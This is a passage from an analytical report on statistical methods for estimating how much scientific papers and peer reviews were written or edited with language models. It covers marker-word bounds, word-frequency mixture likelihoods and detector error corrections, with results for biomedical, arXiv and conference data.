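| Words in the set | Expected share (p) | Observed share (q) | Bound on b | Bound if p is wrong by one point |
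|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 10% to 12% |
| 10 | 65% | 81% | 46% | 44% to 47% |
| 30 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 50% | 35% to 60% |

With ten marker words, 97% of assisted abstracts contain at least one, so setting r to 1 is nearly correct. With thirty, it is almost exactly correct, but nearly every human abstract also contains a marker. The estimate then depends entirely on the roughly 4% of human abstracts that don't, and an error of one point in p can move the result by 15 points.

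To balance these problems, Holzwarth and colleagues sorted the 379 style words of the earlier study by frequency and built sets by starting with the rarest words and adding more common ones. They calculated the bound for each set, discarded any with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the highest that remained. The 200 rarest words gave a bound of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than half the bound from "these" alone. In the best sets, nearly every text contained a marker, so r must have been close to 1. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore treat the highest bound as an estimate of b itself, whereas Kobak and colleagues had claimed only a minimum.

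They tested this step on simulated collections of 100,000 texts where they had set the true value of b, and their estimates were within two points of it every time. But they took the human word frequencies directly from the simulation instead of extrapolating them. The test therefore shows that the choice of words works when p is right, but not whether p is right for real papers in 2025.

### Biomedical papers at the end of 2025

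Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 open-access papers in English from 2017 to 2025, all divided into an introduction, methods, results and discussion. They estimated that 19% of full papers showed signs of model assistance in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The estimate for December 2025 alone was 89%.

They also repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, because long sections offer more opportunities to use a model and more room for its favourite words. These are the estimates for December 2025:

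| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

In the last row, length does not create a false excess by itself, because p also comes from full papers, but it does change what the estimate measures. The 89% is the share of papers with assistance anywhere in them, while a passage picked at random from a paper shows signs of it only 40% of the time. Authors seem to have used models mostly for the discussion and the abstract, and less for describing what they did in the laboratory.

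The 2024 estimate for abstracts, 31%, is more than twice the 13.5% that Kobak and colleagues reported for the same year. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to gaps being a weak measure. Some of the difference may come from the sample, since Kobak and colleagues covered all of PubMed and found larger gaps at some big open-access publishers.

In 2025 the estimate for full papers was 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere, with the United Kingdom at 28% and South Korea at 85%. Authors who write in a second language have more reason to want help with their English. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and removing the overused words.

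The 37% estimate is also sensitive to the assumed baseline. In the English-speaking countries, 92% of papers already contained at least one marker in 2022, and 96% did in 2025. If the share among human-written papers had stayed at 92%, the formula would give 50%. The published figure implies an expected share of about 94%, so raising the baseline by about two points lowers the estimate by 13 points. In other countries, the share rose from 79% to 95%, and the same change in the baseline would hardly affect the estimate.

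The country figures also show a weakness in the formula, which uses the same p for every author. Suppose that, without a model, half of all authors would use a marker in 60% of their papers and the other half in 80%, for an average of 70%. If only the first half adopt models, and all their papers then contain a marker, the observed share is 90%. The formula gives 0.20/0.30, or 67%, although the true share of assisted papers is 50%. The 20-point gap is still a safe minimum, but the formula's tighter bound is too high.

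Something like this may have happened in the biomedical data, where the authors who used fewer markers before ChatGPT apparently adopted models most. With the word list from the country comparison, the estimate for all papers together is 68%, but the average of the two country groups, weighted by their number of papers, is only about 61%. Papers with no recorded country and changes in each group's share over the years may explain some of the difference. Even so, Holzwarth and colleagues go too far when they call their approach free of assumptions.

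### Computer science

These estimates don't cover computer science as a whole. The nearest figure in the PubMed data is for computation journals, where Kobak and colleagues found a gap of about 20% in 2024, and 41% for papers from China. These journals publish computing research with a biomedical connection. They also tend to publish faster than clinical journals, so new writing habits appear in them sooner.

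Gray searched the full text of journal articles in Dimensions, a database that covers every discipline, for articles containing at least two of eight markers, including "additionally", "pivotal" and "noteworthy". To predict the 2024 count, Gray took the fastest yearly growth between 2016 and 2022 and assumed it had continued for two more years, which is a cautious baseline. The actual count exceeded the prediction by about 731,000 articles, or 12% of the year's output. As a check, Gray ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which language models are not expected to overuse, and found an excess of 0.6% for any one of the colours and none for pairs.

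Applying Holzwarth and colleagues' formula to Gray's counts raises the estimate from 12% to only about 14%, still far below their 52% for biomedical papers in the same year. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of marker words. Many assisted papers will not contain two of the eight markers, so r is well below 1.

In information and computing sciences, articles with two of the markers were 2.9 times as common in 2024 as in 2016 to 2022. The figure was 3.7 for engineering and 1.3 for philosophy. The rise in computing also came early, with growth of 51% in 2023 and 56% in 2024. These ratios depend on how rare the words were before, so they don't measure prevalence, and Gray doesn't give the share of assisted papers for individual subjects. The search also excluded conference papers and preprints (versions posted online before or without formal publication), which make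 up most of the important papers in computer science.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, compared 403,247 abstracts in artificial intelligence on the preprint server arXiv with preprints in statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They measured how much the trend in each word's frequency steepened after November 2022, relative to how much that frequency used to vary. Marker words as a group accelerated in all four fields, most of all in artificial intelligence. The word "across" showed the most consistent change, which was also strongest in artificial intelligence. Hubarava and Ineichen deliberately do not attribute the changes to language models, and they do not estimate how many authors used one.

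Word-based estimates are particularly difficult in computer science because its topics change quickly and language models are one of them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 20,259 computational linguistics papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. "Prompt" became more common and "embedding" less so because research had moved on. Other changes were stylistic, such as shifts from "use" to "utilize" and from "then" to "subsequently". To separate the two kinds of change, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 passages from older papers and looked for words whose frequency changed in the same direction as in the newer papers. The results strengthen the case that models caused some of the stylistic change, but they do not show how many papers were affected.

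Marker words therefore show that computer scientists adopted language models early and in large numbers. The 20% for computation journals is the only figure here that can serve as a minimum share of papers that used them. It is two years old and comes from journals at the edge of computer science.

### When people change how they write

The method counts every excess as model use, so its estimates are wrong if people's own vocabulary has changed. An author who has read hundreds of model-assisted papers may start writing "crucial" and "insights" without help. If 38% of human-written abstracts would now contain "these", instead of the expected 33%, the bound for December 2025 falls from 25% to 19%. A pooled set can be much more sensitive to such a change, as the results for the English-speaking countries show.

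Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge evidence of such borrowing in speech, but believe its effect is smaller and slower than that of direct editing. They point out that their results roughly agree with surveys of researchers. This agreement gives their results only some support, because the surveys covered people and particular uses, while the word counts cover papers.

Patterns within documents are a better test of whether authors picked up fashionable words or a model rewrote the text. Words that authors adopted one at a time should spread fairly independently, whereas a model's rewrite should introduce several together. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that 59% of the biomedical papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore", and that such pairings had become much more common since 2022. Lee (2026),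 in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, found that declining words were less common in abstracts that contained rising ones. In 2026, a plain Korean verb for "look into" appeared in 7.3% of abstracts with a rising marker and in 12.7% of the others. Both results are consistent with models rewriting whole texts, though they do not quite exclude a person who has adopted the whole style, as Lee concedes.

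People can also avoid the markers. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, provide evidence that authors dropped publicised words in 2024, as "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts after March and April of that year. Other researchers had attributed the decline to a new OpenAI model, GPT-4o, but it came out in May, after the decline had started. Authors can also ask a model to avoid marker words, though when Geng and Trotta tried this with four words while having a model revise abstracts, it used them less but did not stop.

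In *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*, Mak and Walasek (2025) studied 4,820 reports by psychology undergraduates and found that words that ChatGPT overuses became much more common until 2024, then less common in 2025. They suggest that students may have been hiding their use of models, so the decline does not necessarily mean that fewer students were using them.

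The words that models overuse also change as new models are released, so a fixed list of markers will miss more and more assisted text. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had 11 models from different years rewrite or title the same 2,000 papers. The newer models had mostly stopped using "delve" and "intricate", while some favoured "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words became more common in real titles from 2025. The frequency of "together" in arXiv abstracts first fell and then rose sharply, probably because older and newer models use it at different rates.

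Updating the list creates another risk, because among thousands of words, some will separate newer abstracts from older ones by chance or because of a new topic. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) is exposed to this risk. It estimated that 26.9% of abstracts in 2025 were model-influenced, using the words that best separated recent abstracts from those of 2022. Lee reduced the problem of chance by choosing markers in one half of the Korean journals and measuring them in the other.

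Lee also ran placebo tests, which apply the method to years before ChatGPT, when the correct answer is zero. The pooled gap in these tests was between −0.8 and 2.9 points, so errors of that size can't explain the gap of 33.0 points for 2026. But the formula of Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72.1% for the same year, and when Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, the gap fell to 14.7 points. The increase is real, but its size depends heavily on the formula and the word list.

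Placebo tests also become less informative with time, because they can use only the limited number of years before ChatGPT, while a trend fitted to 2018 to 2022 must be extrapolated further each year. The standard error of the predicted p is about a third larger for 2025 than for 2023, according to the error formula that Holzwarth and colleagues use for yearly data. That calculation assumes that human writing has continued to follow its earlier linear trend, which becomes less plausible each year.

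### Assistance and dishonesty

All these estimates count a text as assisted if a model left a trace in its vocabulary. An author who asks a model to smooth one paragraph of the discussion can add as much to the 89% as one who has it write the entire paper. These traces don't show whether the author or the model supplied the ideas or the first draft. Gray points out that translation and light polishing leave the same kinds of words as generating a whole text.

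The words also don't show whether the help broke a rule. In the invented class of a hundred students, a perfect version of this method would give an estimate of 60, although only 12 broke the rules.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, also dispute the assumption that assisted papers are poor ones. They used a trained classifier, instead of marker words, to sort 69,209 papers in health informatics. The apparently assisted papers more often had first authors outside the English-speaking world, and they were not consistently cited less over equal periods after publication. Citations are a poor measure of honesty, and the classifier makes errors, but the result still weighs against treating signs of model use as signs of bad work.

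Word counts could directly measure forbidden use only at venues that ban all help from language models, because every assisted text is then a violation. Even at those venues, the estimate would not show who broke the rule.

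## Estimates from mixtures of human and machine word frequencies

The formula for marker words, b = (q − p)/(r − p), requires r, the share of machine-assisted texts in which a word appears, but nobody can count r in real papers. Setting r to 1 avoids this problem but gives only a minimum for b. Weixin Liang of Stanford University and colleagues instead had a language model write sample text and counted the words in it. Their method estimates the machine share directly, provided that the sample resembles what people produce with models.

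### The likelihood

Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed the method for peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). Their human sample was the reviews for ICLR from 2018 to 2022, written before ChatGPT existed. For the machine sample, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 review papers in the conference's format. Both samples cover the same kind of research, so differences in word frequency should come from style, not subject.

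They split the samples into sentences. For each word w, they counted the share of human sentences that contain it, p_w, and the share of machine sentences that contain it, r_w. These shares give the probability of a sentence x if a person wrote it:

P(x) = ∏ p_w × ∏ (1 − p_w)

The first product runs over the words in the sentence, and the second over the words in the vocabulary that are missing from it. R(x), the probability of the sentence if a machine wrote it, is the same expression with r_w in place of p_w. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that words occur independently. This assumption is false, but there are far too many possible sentences to estimate the probability of each one separately.

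Now take a new collection of n sentences, x₁ to xₙ, of which an unknown share b came from a machine. The log-likelihood of b is

log L(b) = Σ log[(1 − b)P(xᵢ) + bR(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all n sentences. The estimate is the value of b between 0 and 1 that makes this sum largest. In other words, it is the mixing share under which the observed sentences are most probable.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only one word, which appears in 10% of human sentences and 40% of machine sentences, and that 200 of 1,000 new sentences contain it. The log-likelihood is then

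200 log(0.10 + 0.30b) + 800 log(0.90 − 0.30b)

The log-likelihood is −519 when b is 10%, −500 when b is 33% and −507 when b is 50%. It peaks at exactly one-third, the value the marker-word formula also gives: (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10).

The calculation enters each sentence into the sum as a weighted average of the two possibilities, rather than labelling it as human or machine. Giving each sentence its more probable label would produce a worse estimate here. A sentence with the word is twice as likely to come from a machine as from a person, and a sentence without it is three times as likely to come from a person as from a machine. Labelling would therefore count only the 200 sentences with the word as machine-written, while the best estimate for the group of 1,000 is 333.

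The method needs a large group of texts. In the example, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 sentences but 26 points for a single review of average length at these conferences (26 sentences). A larger vocabulary reduces both errors, but one review still contains very little evidence.

### Tests with known answers

To test the method, Liang's group mixed generated reviews with human ones from three conferences in 2022 and 2023, all written before ChatGPT was released, and varied the machine share from 0% to 25%. Every estimate was within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. The method slightly overestimated low shares and slightly underestimated high ones. For ICLR, it estimated 1.6% when the true share was 0%, and 23.3% when the true share was 25%.

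Liang and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on the same data to label sentences one at a time. When 25% of the NeurIPS sentences were machine-written, the classifier estimated 13.8% and the mixture method estimated 24.1%.

These results are good, but in the main tests GPT-4 wrote both the reference sample and the machine part of each mixture, from similar instructions. When the group used a much longer and more detailed prompt for the test reviews, the largest error rose to 3.9 points. The model was still writing a review from a paper, and real reviewers may ask for something quite different.

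### Peer reviews in 2023

The group then applied the method to real reviews from four conferences held after ChatGPT's release. Two of these are new here: the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) and EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. The main estimates used only adjectives, because these gave the steadiest results, but the group repeated the analysis with other kinds of word:

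| Reviews | Adjectives | Adverbs | Verbs | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 10.6% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 9.1% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| CoRL 2023 | 6.5% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 16.9% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 25.5% |

People quote the 16.9% estimate for EMNLP most often, but it is the least secure of the four. The estimates for ICLR and NeurIPS hardly depend on the kind of word used, but those for EMNLP range from 11.7% to 25.5%. The group also had no EMNLP reviews from before ChatGPT, so it could not check how the method performs on human reviews from that conference. Reviewers in natural language processing may use a different vocabulary from the ICLR reviewers who supplied the human sample. EMNLP still likely had the most machine text, since its estimate is the highest in every column.

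Some patterns within conferences suggest that reviewers may turn to a model when they are short of time. At ICLR, the estimate was 11.3% for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to the authors' responses and 3.6% for those who replied four or more times. These are correlations, and the group does not claim to know the cause.

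### Computer science papers in 2024

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) next studied research papers, in *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*. A model given only a title will invent results, so they produced their machine sample from human-written paragraphs. GPT-3.5, an older, free OpenAI model, reduced each paragraph to bullet points and then expanded these into a new paragraph. This keeps the content roughly constant and imitates an author who has a model turn their notes into prose.

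The human sample came from papers posted in 2020, and this time the group used the whole vocabulary. On mixtures made with papers from 2022, the errors stayed below 3.5 points. The follow-up, Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 and extended the series by seven months. These are the estimates for abstracts:

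| Field or source | November 2022 | February 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 14.4% | 18.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Nature and 14 related journals | 3.4% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

All rows except the last cover arXiv preprints. The November 2022 figures should be close to zero, so they show how large the method's false positives are. The rise in computer science began about five months after ChatGPT's release. By September 2024, the estimate was 19.6% for introductions, slightly lower than for abstracts, and the estimates for methods and experiments were lower than for introductions and conclusions.

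These levels date from when ChatGPT was less than two years old, so they are not estimates for 2026.

The two papers also compared groups of computer science abstracts:

| Group | February 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First author posted three or more preprints in 2023 | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| First author posted two or fewer | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| More similar to the nearest other abstract | 22.2% | 23.0% |
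| Less similar | 14.7% | 18.7% |
| Paper of up to 5,000 words | 17.7% | 22.0% |
| Longer paper | 13.6% | 19.3% |

Pressure to publish could explain these gaps, because people who write many short papers in crowded fields have the most to gain from writing faster. But all three gaps were smaller in September than in February, as would happen if the habit spread from early adopters to everyone else. The gap for similarity may also have shrunk because the group changed the software it used to measure similarity. The link with length did not hold in computational linguistics, where the sample was small.

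Similarity is the hardest of the three to interpret, because it could be a result of using models rather than a reason for it. Liang and colleagues compared papers from 2023 with those from 2022. The 2023 papers with high and low estimated use were about equally close to the 2022 papers, so they seem to have come from equally crowded fields. Among the 2023 papers, those with high estimated use were closer to one another, which suggests that the models made abstracts more alike.

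The group also looked for disclosures in 200 random computer science papers from February 2024, and found two.

### Sentences, papers and authors

The February figure of 17.5% is a share of the sentences in abstracts, but Stanford HAI's news article *How Much Research Is Being Written by Large Language Models?* (2024) reported it as the share of computer science papers having "at least some content drafted by AI".

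If a model substantially reworked 1,400 of the 8,000 sentences in 1,000 eight-sentence abstracts, those sentences could fill 175 abstracts or be spread across all 1,000, with one or two in each. The share of abstracts with at least some reworked text could therefore be anything from 17.5% to 100%. The share of papers with reworked text could be higher than the share of abstracts, because an author may use a model only for the introduction. The share of authors who used a model could differ from both, since most papers have several authors and some authors write many papers.

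The estimate is only roughly a share of sentences, because the likelihood allows just two kinds of sentence, one with human word frequencies and one with those of the machine sample. A sentence that a person wrote and a model lightly polished fits neither kind. If polishing moves the word frequencies a third of the way towards those of the machine sample, three polished sentences will add about as much to the estimate as one fully generated sentence. The method therefore measures how far the collection's word frequencies have moved towards those of the machine sample, so a different machine sample gives a different estimate.

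### Why one group found 35% and another 18%

Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, studied a million arXiv abstracts and estimated about 35% for the most recent ones in computer science. Holzwarth and colleagues compare this with Liang's 17.5%, which they round to 18%, and treat the two as results from the same data. Geng and Trotta's last group of abstracts ran from about mid-October 2023 to early January 2024, and Liang's figure is for February. Use was rising, so Liang's later estimate should have been higher.

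Geng and Trotta made their machine sample by giving GPT-3.5 real abstracts from before ChatGPT with the instruction "Revise the following sentences". In computer science, this roughly doubled the frequency of "significant" and cut that of "is" by 14%. They then looked for the share of revised text that best explained the changes in real abstracts, using words that had become rarer as well as words that had become more common. Their estimate is

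b = Σ h_w x_w / Σ x_w²

where h_w is the observed change in the frequency of word w since before ChatGPT, x_w is the change that would have occurred if the model had revised every abstract, and the sums run over the chosen words. This is an ordinary least-squares fit, and words that revision changes a lot have the most influence on it.

The machine sample probably explains most of the difference between the two results. In the earlier one-word example, the word appeared in 20% of the new sentences and 10% of human ones, and a machine frequency of 40% gave an estimate of 33%. If the machine frequency is 70% instead, the estimate for the same new sentences is 0.10/0.60, or 17%, because a smaller share of machine text is enough to account for the increase.

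A model that revises an abstract keeps much of the author's wording, while one that expands bullet points supplies nearly all the words. Expanded text should therefore differ more from human writing, and a method that uses it as the reference should give lower estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap to both prompts and models. Since both groups used versions of GPT-3.5, the prompts are the more likely cause. The two statistical methods also differ, and neither group tried the other's machine sample, so it is unknown exactly how much each factor contributes.

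Geng and Trotta's own tests support this explanation. They made mixtures in which the model had received a slightly different instruction, to "rewrite" a paragraph "from an academic paper". They kept their original sample as the reference, and most of the estimates were too high. Geng and Trotta think the more precise instruction made the model change the word frequencies more.

The estimates also depend on which model writes the machine sample. When Liang and colleagues generated their machine reviews with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, the estimate for EMNLP rose from 16.9% to 24.0% and the one for ICLR from 10.6% to 16.3%. (Their appendix prints the same numbers again as results for whole reviews, but the figures for the years before ChatGPT match only the GPT-3.5 tests.) In mixtures where GPT-4 had written the machine part, the GPT-3.5 sample gave estimates up to 5.4 percentage points too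 high. The group describes its findings as robust to the change of model, which is fair for the upward trend but not for the size of the estimates.

### What a realistic sample would contain

The right machine sample would match how authors used models in the period under study, with the same tasks and models in the same proportions. Surveys give some idea of the tasks. In a survey of 816 researchers from late 2023 and early 2024, listed by Holzwarth and colleagues, 50% had used a model to fix grammar or rephrase text, 24% to rewrite it in another style and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. In another survey, of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft.

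In the surveys, more researchers used models to edit than to draft, so the prompt "revise the following sentences" imitates the typical user better than a prompt to expand bullet points. But the surveys count people, not sentences, and a researcher who drafts whole sections with a model contributes much more machine text than one who has it fix a few clumsy phrases.

Very light editing by a language model barely raises the estimate. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread old ICLR reviews with as few changes as possible, and the estimate rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%, although the model had processed every review. The estimate for abstracts rose by about one percentage point. The method detected almost all of the text that the model had expanded from outlines. When such text made up 25% of a mixture, the estimates were between 20.5% and 22.7%. Most real editing falls between proofreading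 and expanding an outline, and the group did not test that range.

The two estimates are therefore better read as depending on different assumptions about how people used the models. If everyone who used a model gave it an instruction like Geng and Trotta's, about 35% of the text in computer science abstracts had gone through one by the start of 2024. If everyone worked from bullet points, the figure was about 18%. People did both, and also used models for translation and proofreading. These uses are hard to separate by word frequencies alone, because a large amount of revised text can produce the same frequencies as a smaller amount of expanded text. Geng and Trotta avoid the problem by calling their result an "impact" rather than a proportion, and they point out that it could exceed 100% if writers used prompts that changed the wording more than Geng and Trotta's did.

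The method combines polishing and generation into one estimate, giving each an unknown weight. This seriously limits its use for measuring dishonesty, because many rules treat the two differently. The trend over time is more reliable than the level, but only while people keep using models in much the same way. A sample of GPT-3.5 text was reasonable for early 2024, but it would be a poor guide to papers from 2026 because newer models no longer use some of the words that distinguished older models' text. A current estimate requires a newly generated sample.

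### Whether a model's wording runs through the whole paper

One way to tell editing from generation is to look at where the model's words appear. Words that models overuse should be spread throughout a paper if the author had a model polish a finished draft, but clustered if the author pasted in a generated paragraph. DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, looked for such clusters in 2,408 arXiv papers from all fields, posted between January 2023 and May 2025. They used only the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion or discussion.

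DeHaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite sections of papers from 2021, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the rewritten versions than in the originals. They then used a standard algorithm to search each newer paper for points where the scores shifted. They made the algorithm stricter until it found no shift, and used that level of strictness as a measure of clumping.

To check the measure, DeHaan and colleagues had the model add a paragraph to human texts, lengthening them by about a fifth. Average clumping was 0.45 in these texts, 0.39 in the untouched originals and 0.34 in texts the model had rewritten completely. In the real papers, they found no relation between clumping and the amount of model-like wording after adjusting for length (correlation −0.02). Papers with a lot of model-like wording in one section also tended to have a lot in the others. They conclude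 that authors who use models mostly apply them to the whole text, and that generating only part of a paper is "highly uncommon".

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. In their own check, an added paragraph raised clumping and a complete rewrite lowered it. If some authors added paragraphs and others rewrote whole texts, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. The scores of individual texts also varied by about 0.15 around each average, much more than the 0.06 difference between texts with an added paragraph and untouched ones. A modest number of papers with generated paragraphs could easily have gone unnoticed.

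The measure also cannot distinguish a paper that a model edited throughout from one that it wrote throughout, as DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that editing is more likely, but the evidence for that has to come from other sources, such as surveys in which more researchers report using models to edit than to draft.

The even spread may not extend to the omitted sections. Liang's group found less machine wording in methods and experiments than in introductions. In biomedical papers, whole methods sections showed signs of model use much more often than random passages from them, so Holzwarth and colleagues infer that authors used models for only some parts of those sections.

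## Counting flagged documents and correcting for detector errors

The mixture method estimates how much machine wording a collection contains, but not how many papers contain it. A detector classifies each text, so researchers can count the texts it flags, but they then have to correct the count for the detector's mistakes.

### From a text to a flag

Most commercial detectors are neural networks trained on texts by people and texts by language models. The developer adjusts the network until it gives high scores to the machine texts and low scores to the human ones. The network then gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1. The chance that a model wrote the text also depends on how common machine writing is among the texts being checked, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance.

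A detector flags a text when its score exceeds a threshold. If a developer scores 1,000 human texts and sets the threshold so that only the ten highest scores exceed it, the false positive rate on those texts is 1%. A higher threshold would flag fewer human texts but miss more machine text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set their thresholds this way before scoring 5.1 million web pages.

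Some detectors also have a label for mixed text, and others split a long paper into segments and score each one. Anyone counting flagged documents must then decide whether a mixed text counts, or how many segments must be flagged for the whole paper to count.

### From flags to prevalence

The flagged texts include both machine-written ones that the detector catches and human ones that it gets wrong, so the marker-word formula applies here too, with a flag in place of a marker word:

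prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

If a detector flags 20% of papers and never flags a human one, the prevalence is 0.20/0.95, or 21%, if it catches 95% of machine-written papers. If it catches only half of them, the prevalence is 40%. False positives pull the estimate down:

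| False positive rate | Prevalence if the detector catches 95% | Prevalence if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 40% |
| 1% | 20% | 39% |
| 5% | 17% | 33% |

At a flag rate of 20%, one point of false positives hardly matters. At a flag rate of 2%, it would halve the estimate.

In the invented class of a hundred students, the detector flagged 24 reports. Those flags give two correct estimates, depending on what is being counted. The detector flags 10% of reports without generated passages and 80% of reports with them, so the formula gives 0.14/0.70, or 20%, as the share containing generated passages. It flags 5% of reports written without any help from a model and 37% of those written with some, so the formula gives about 60% as the share written with help.

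*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when the detector flags human and machine texts at the same rate. It also performs badly when the two rates are close, because it divides any chance error in the overall flag rate by the difference between them. For example, a flag rate of 20% among 1,000 papers has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If the detector flags half of the machine-written papers and none of the human-written ones, the margin on the corrected estimate is about 5 points, even if both of those rates are known exactly.

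### Where the two error rates come from

The correction worked in the class example because the error rates came from that class. Researchers usually have to take these rates from elsewhere, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that the correction requires unbiased accuracy figures for the particular application.

Visokay and colleagues show how much a detector's error rates can differ from those measured on other texts. They set the threshold of their main detector, a free version of Pangram's, to give 1% false positives on standard English test texts. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The true positive rate for fully generated English text was 89.9% when the test set included texts from the collection used to train the detector, and 72.5%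 when it didn't. If 20% of documents are flagged and the false positive rate is 4.5%, leaving those texts out raises the estimated prevalence from 18% to 23%.

They used a statistical model that treats the error rates as uncertain and lets them vary with the language, length and type of page. Its intervals reflect the uncertainty better than those from a formula with two fixed error rates, but the model still needs labelled machine text that resembles the machine text on the pages being studied.

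In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested detectors on scientific passages of about 500 words written by three leading models. With a plain prompt, Pangram caught all 99 passages and its competitor GPTZero caught 98. When the models were shown five passages by a real scientist and told to imitate the style, Pangram caught 74 and GPTZero 75. If a detector with no false positives flagged 20% of papers, the prevalence would therefore be 20% if all the model-written papers came from plain prompts, and about 27% if they all came from imitation prompts. None of the tested passages was a human draft polished by a model, so the results don't measure how many edited papers a detector misses. Error rates also change as models and writers' habits change.

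Neither detector flagged any of Epoch's 165 human-written passages from scientific papers, but a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would have about a one in five chance of doing the same.

### Computer science papers on arXiv

In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, partly because so many seemed to be machine-written. It gave no figures, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026) set out to supply them in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*

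The researchers sampled 500 computer science papers a month from 2020 to 2025, 36,000 in all, along with papers in mathematics, physics and statistics. An open language model, Gemma 2, sorted the papers by title and abstract into review papers (including surveys and position papers) and all others. On a test set the researchers had labelled by hand, it identified 91% of the review papers, and 93% of the papers it classified as reviews were reviews.

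Elazar and Antoniak then estimated how common machine writing was in two ways, again from titles and abstracts. They ran the mixture method of Liang's group, which is based on adjectives, on the whole sample. They also ran Pangram, but only on 100 papers a month to save money, and counted a paper as generated if Pangram's label was "possibly AI" or stronger.

As a check, they applied both methods to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none. The word-based method estimated that models had written 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of the others, although the true share was close to zero. People who write review papers apparently favour some of the same adjectives as language models.

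Elazar and Antoniak used those two figures as false positive rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula, with a separate correction for each type of paper. They assumed that the method missed nothing, so the true positive rate was 1. These are the results:

| Method and type of paper | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based, review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Word-based, other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram, review papers | 7.4% | 43.3% |
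| Pangram, other papers | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Reversing the formula gives uncorrected word-based estimates for 2025 of about 38% for review papers and 20% for the others. The correction therefore cut the gap from about 17 points to 9. Without the check on older papers, nearly half of the apparent gap would have been an artefact of how people write reviews.

The word-based estimates were higher than Pangram's in 2023 but lower by 2025. One likely reason is that newer models use fewer of the words that were typical of older ones, so the word-based method now misses more. If its true positive rate were 75% instead of the assumed 100%, the same uncorrected figures would give 40% for review papers and 25% for the others, close to Pangram's results. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the assumption of no misses, though this doesn't prove that misses explain the change.

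The word-based method estimates a share of text, but Elazar and Antoniak treat the result as a share of papers. Pangram does count papers, but its figures for review papers come from a very small sample. About 8% of computer science papers in 2025 were review papers, so the 1,200 papers Pangram checked that year would have included about 95. With so few, the margin of error on the 43.3% is roughly ten points.

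The estimated share of generated papers is still clearly higher among reviews, but far more of the generated papers are of other kinds. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv posted about 12,000 review papers and 142,000 other papers in computer science in 2025. From Pangram's results they calculate that 4,783 review papers and 26,801 other papers were generated, a ratio of almost six. These counts don't quite match the percentages in the table, which would give about 5,300 and 33,000, a ratio of just over six. The word-based method gives a ratio of nearly eight. All three ratios support their main point that most of the generated papers were ordinary research papers.

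These estimates cover only papers that arXiv posted. Its moderators had probably rejected some generated papers, so the share of generated papers among submissions was likely higher.

Subfields differ a good deal. The rates below combine several years, which makes them lower than the figures for 2025:

| Subfield | Review papers | Generated papers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and society | 49.2% | 20.2% |
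| Cryptography and security | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Artificial intelligence | 15.8% | 13.0% |
| Human-computer interaction | 23.3% | 11.3% |
| Software engineering | 23.4% | 10.6% |
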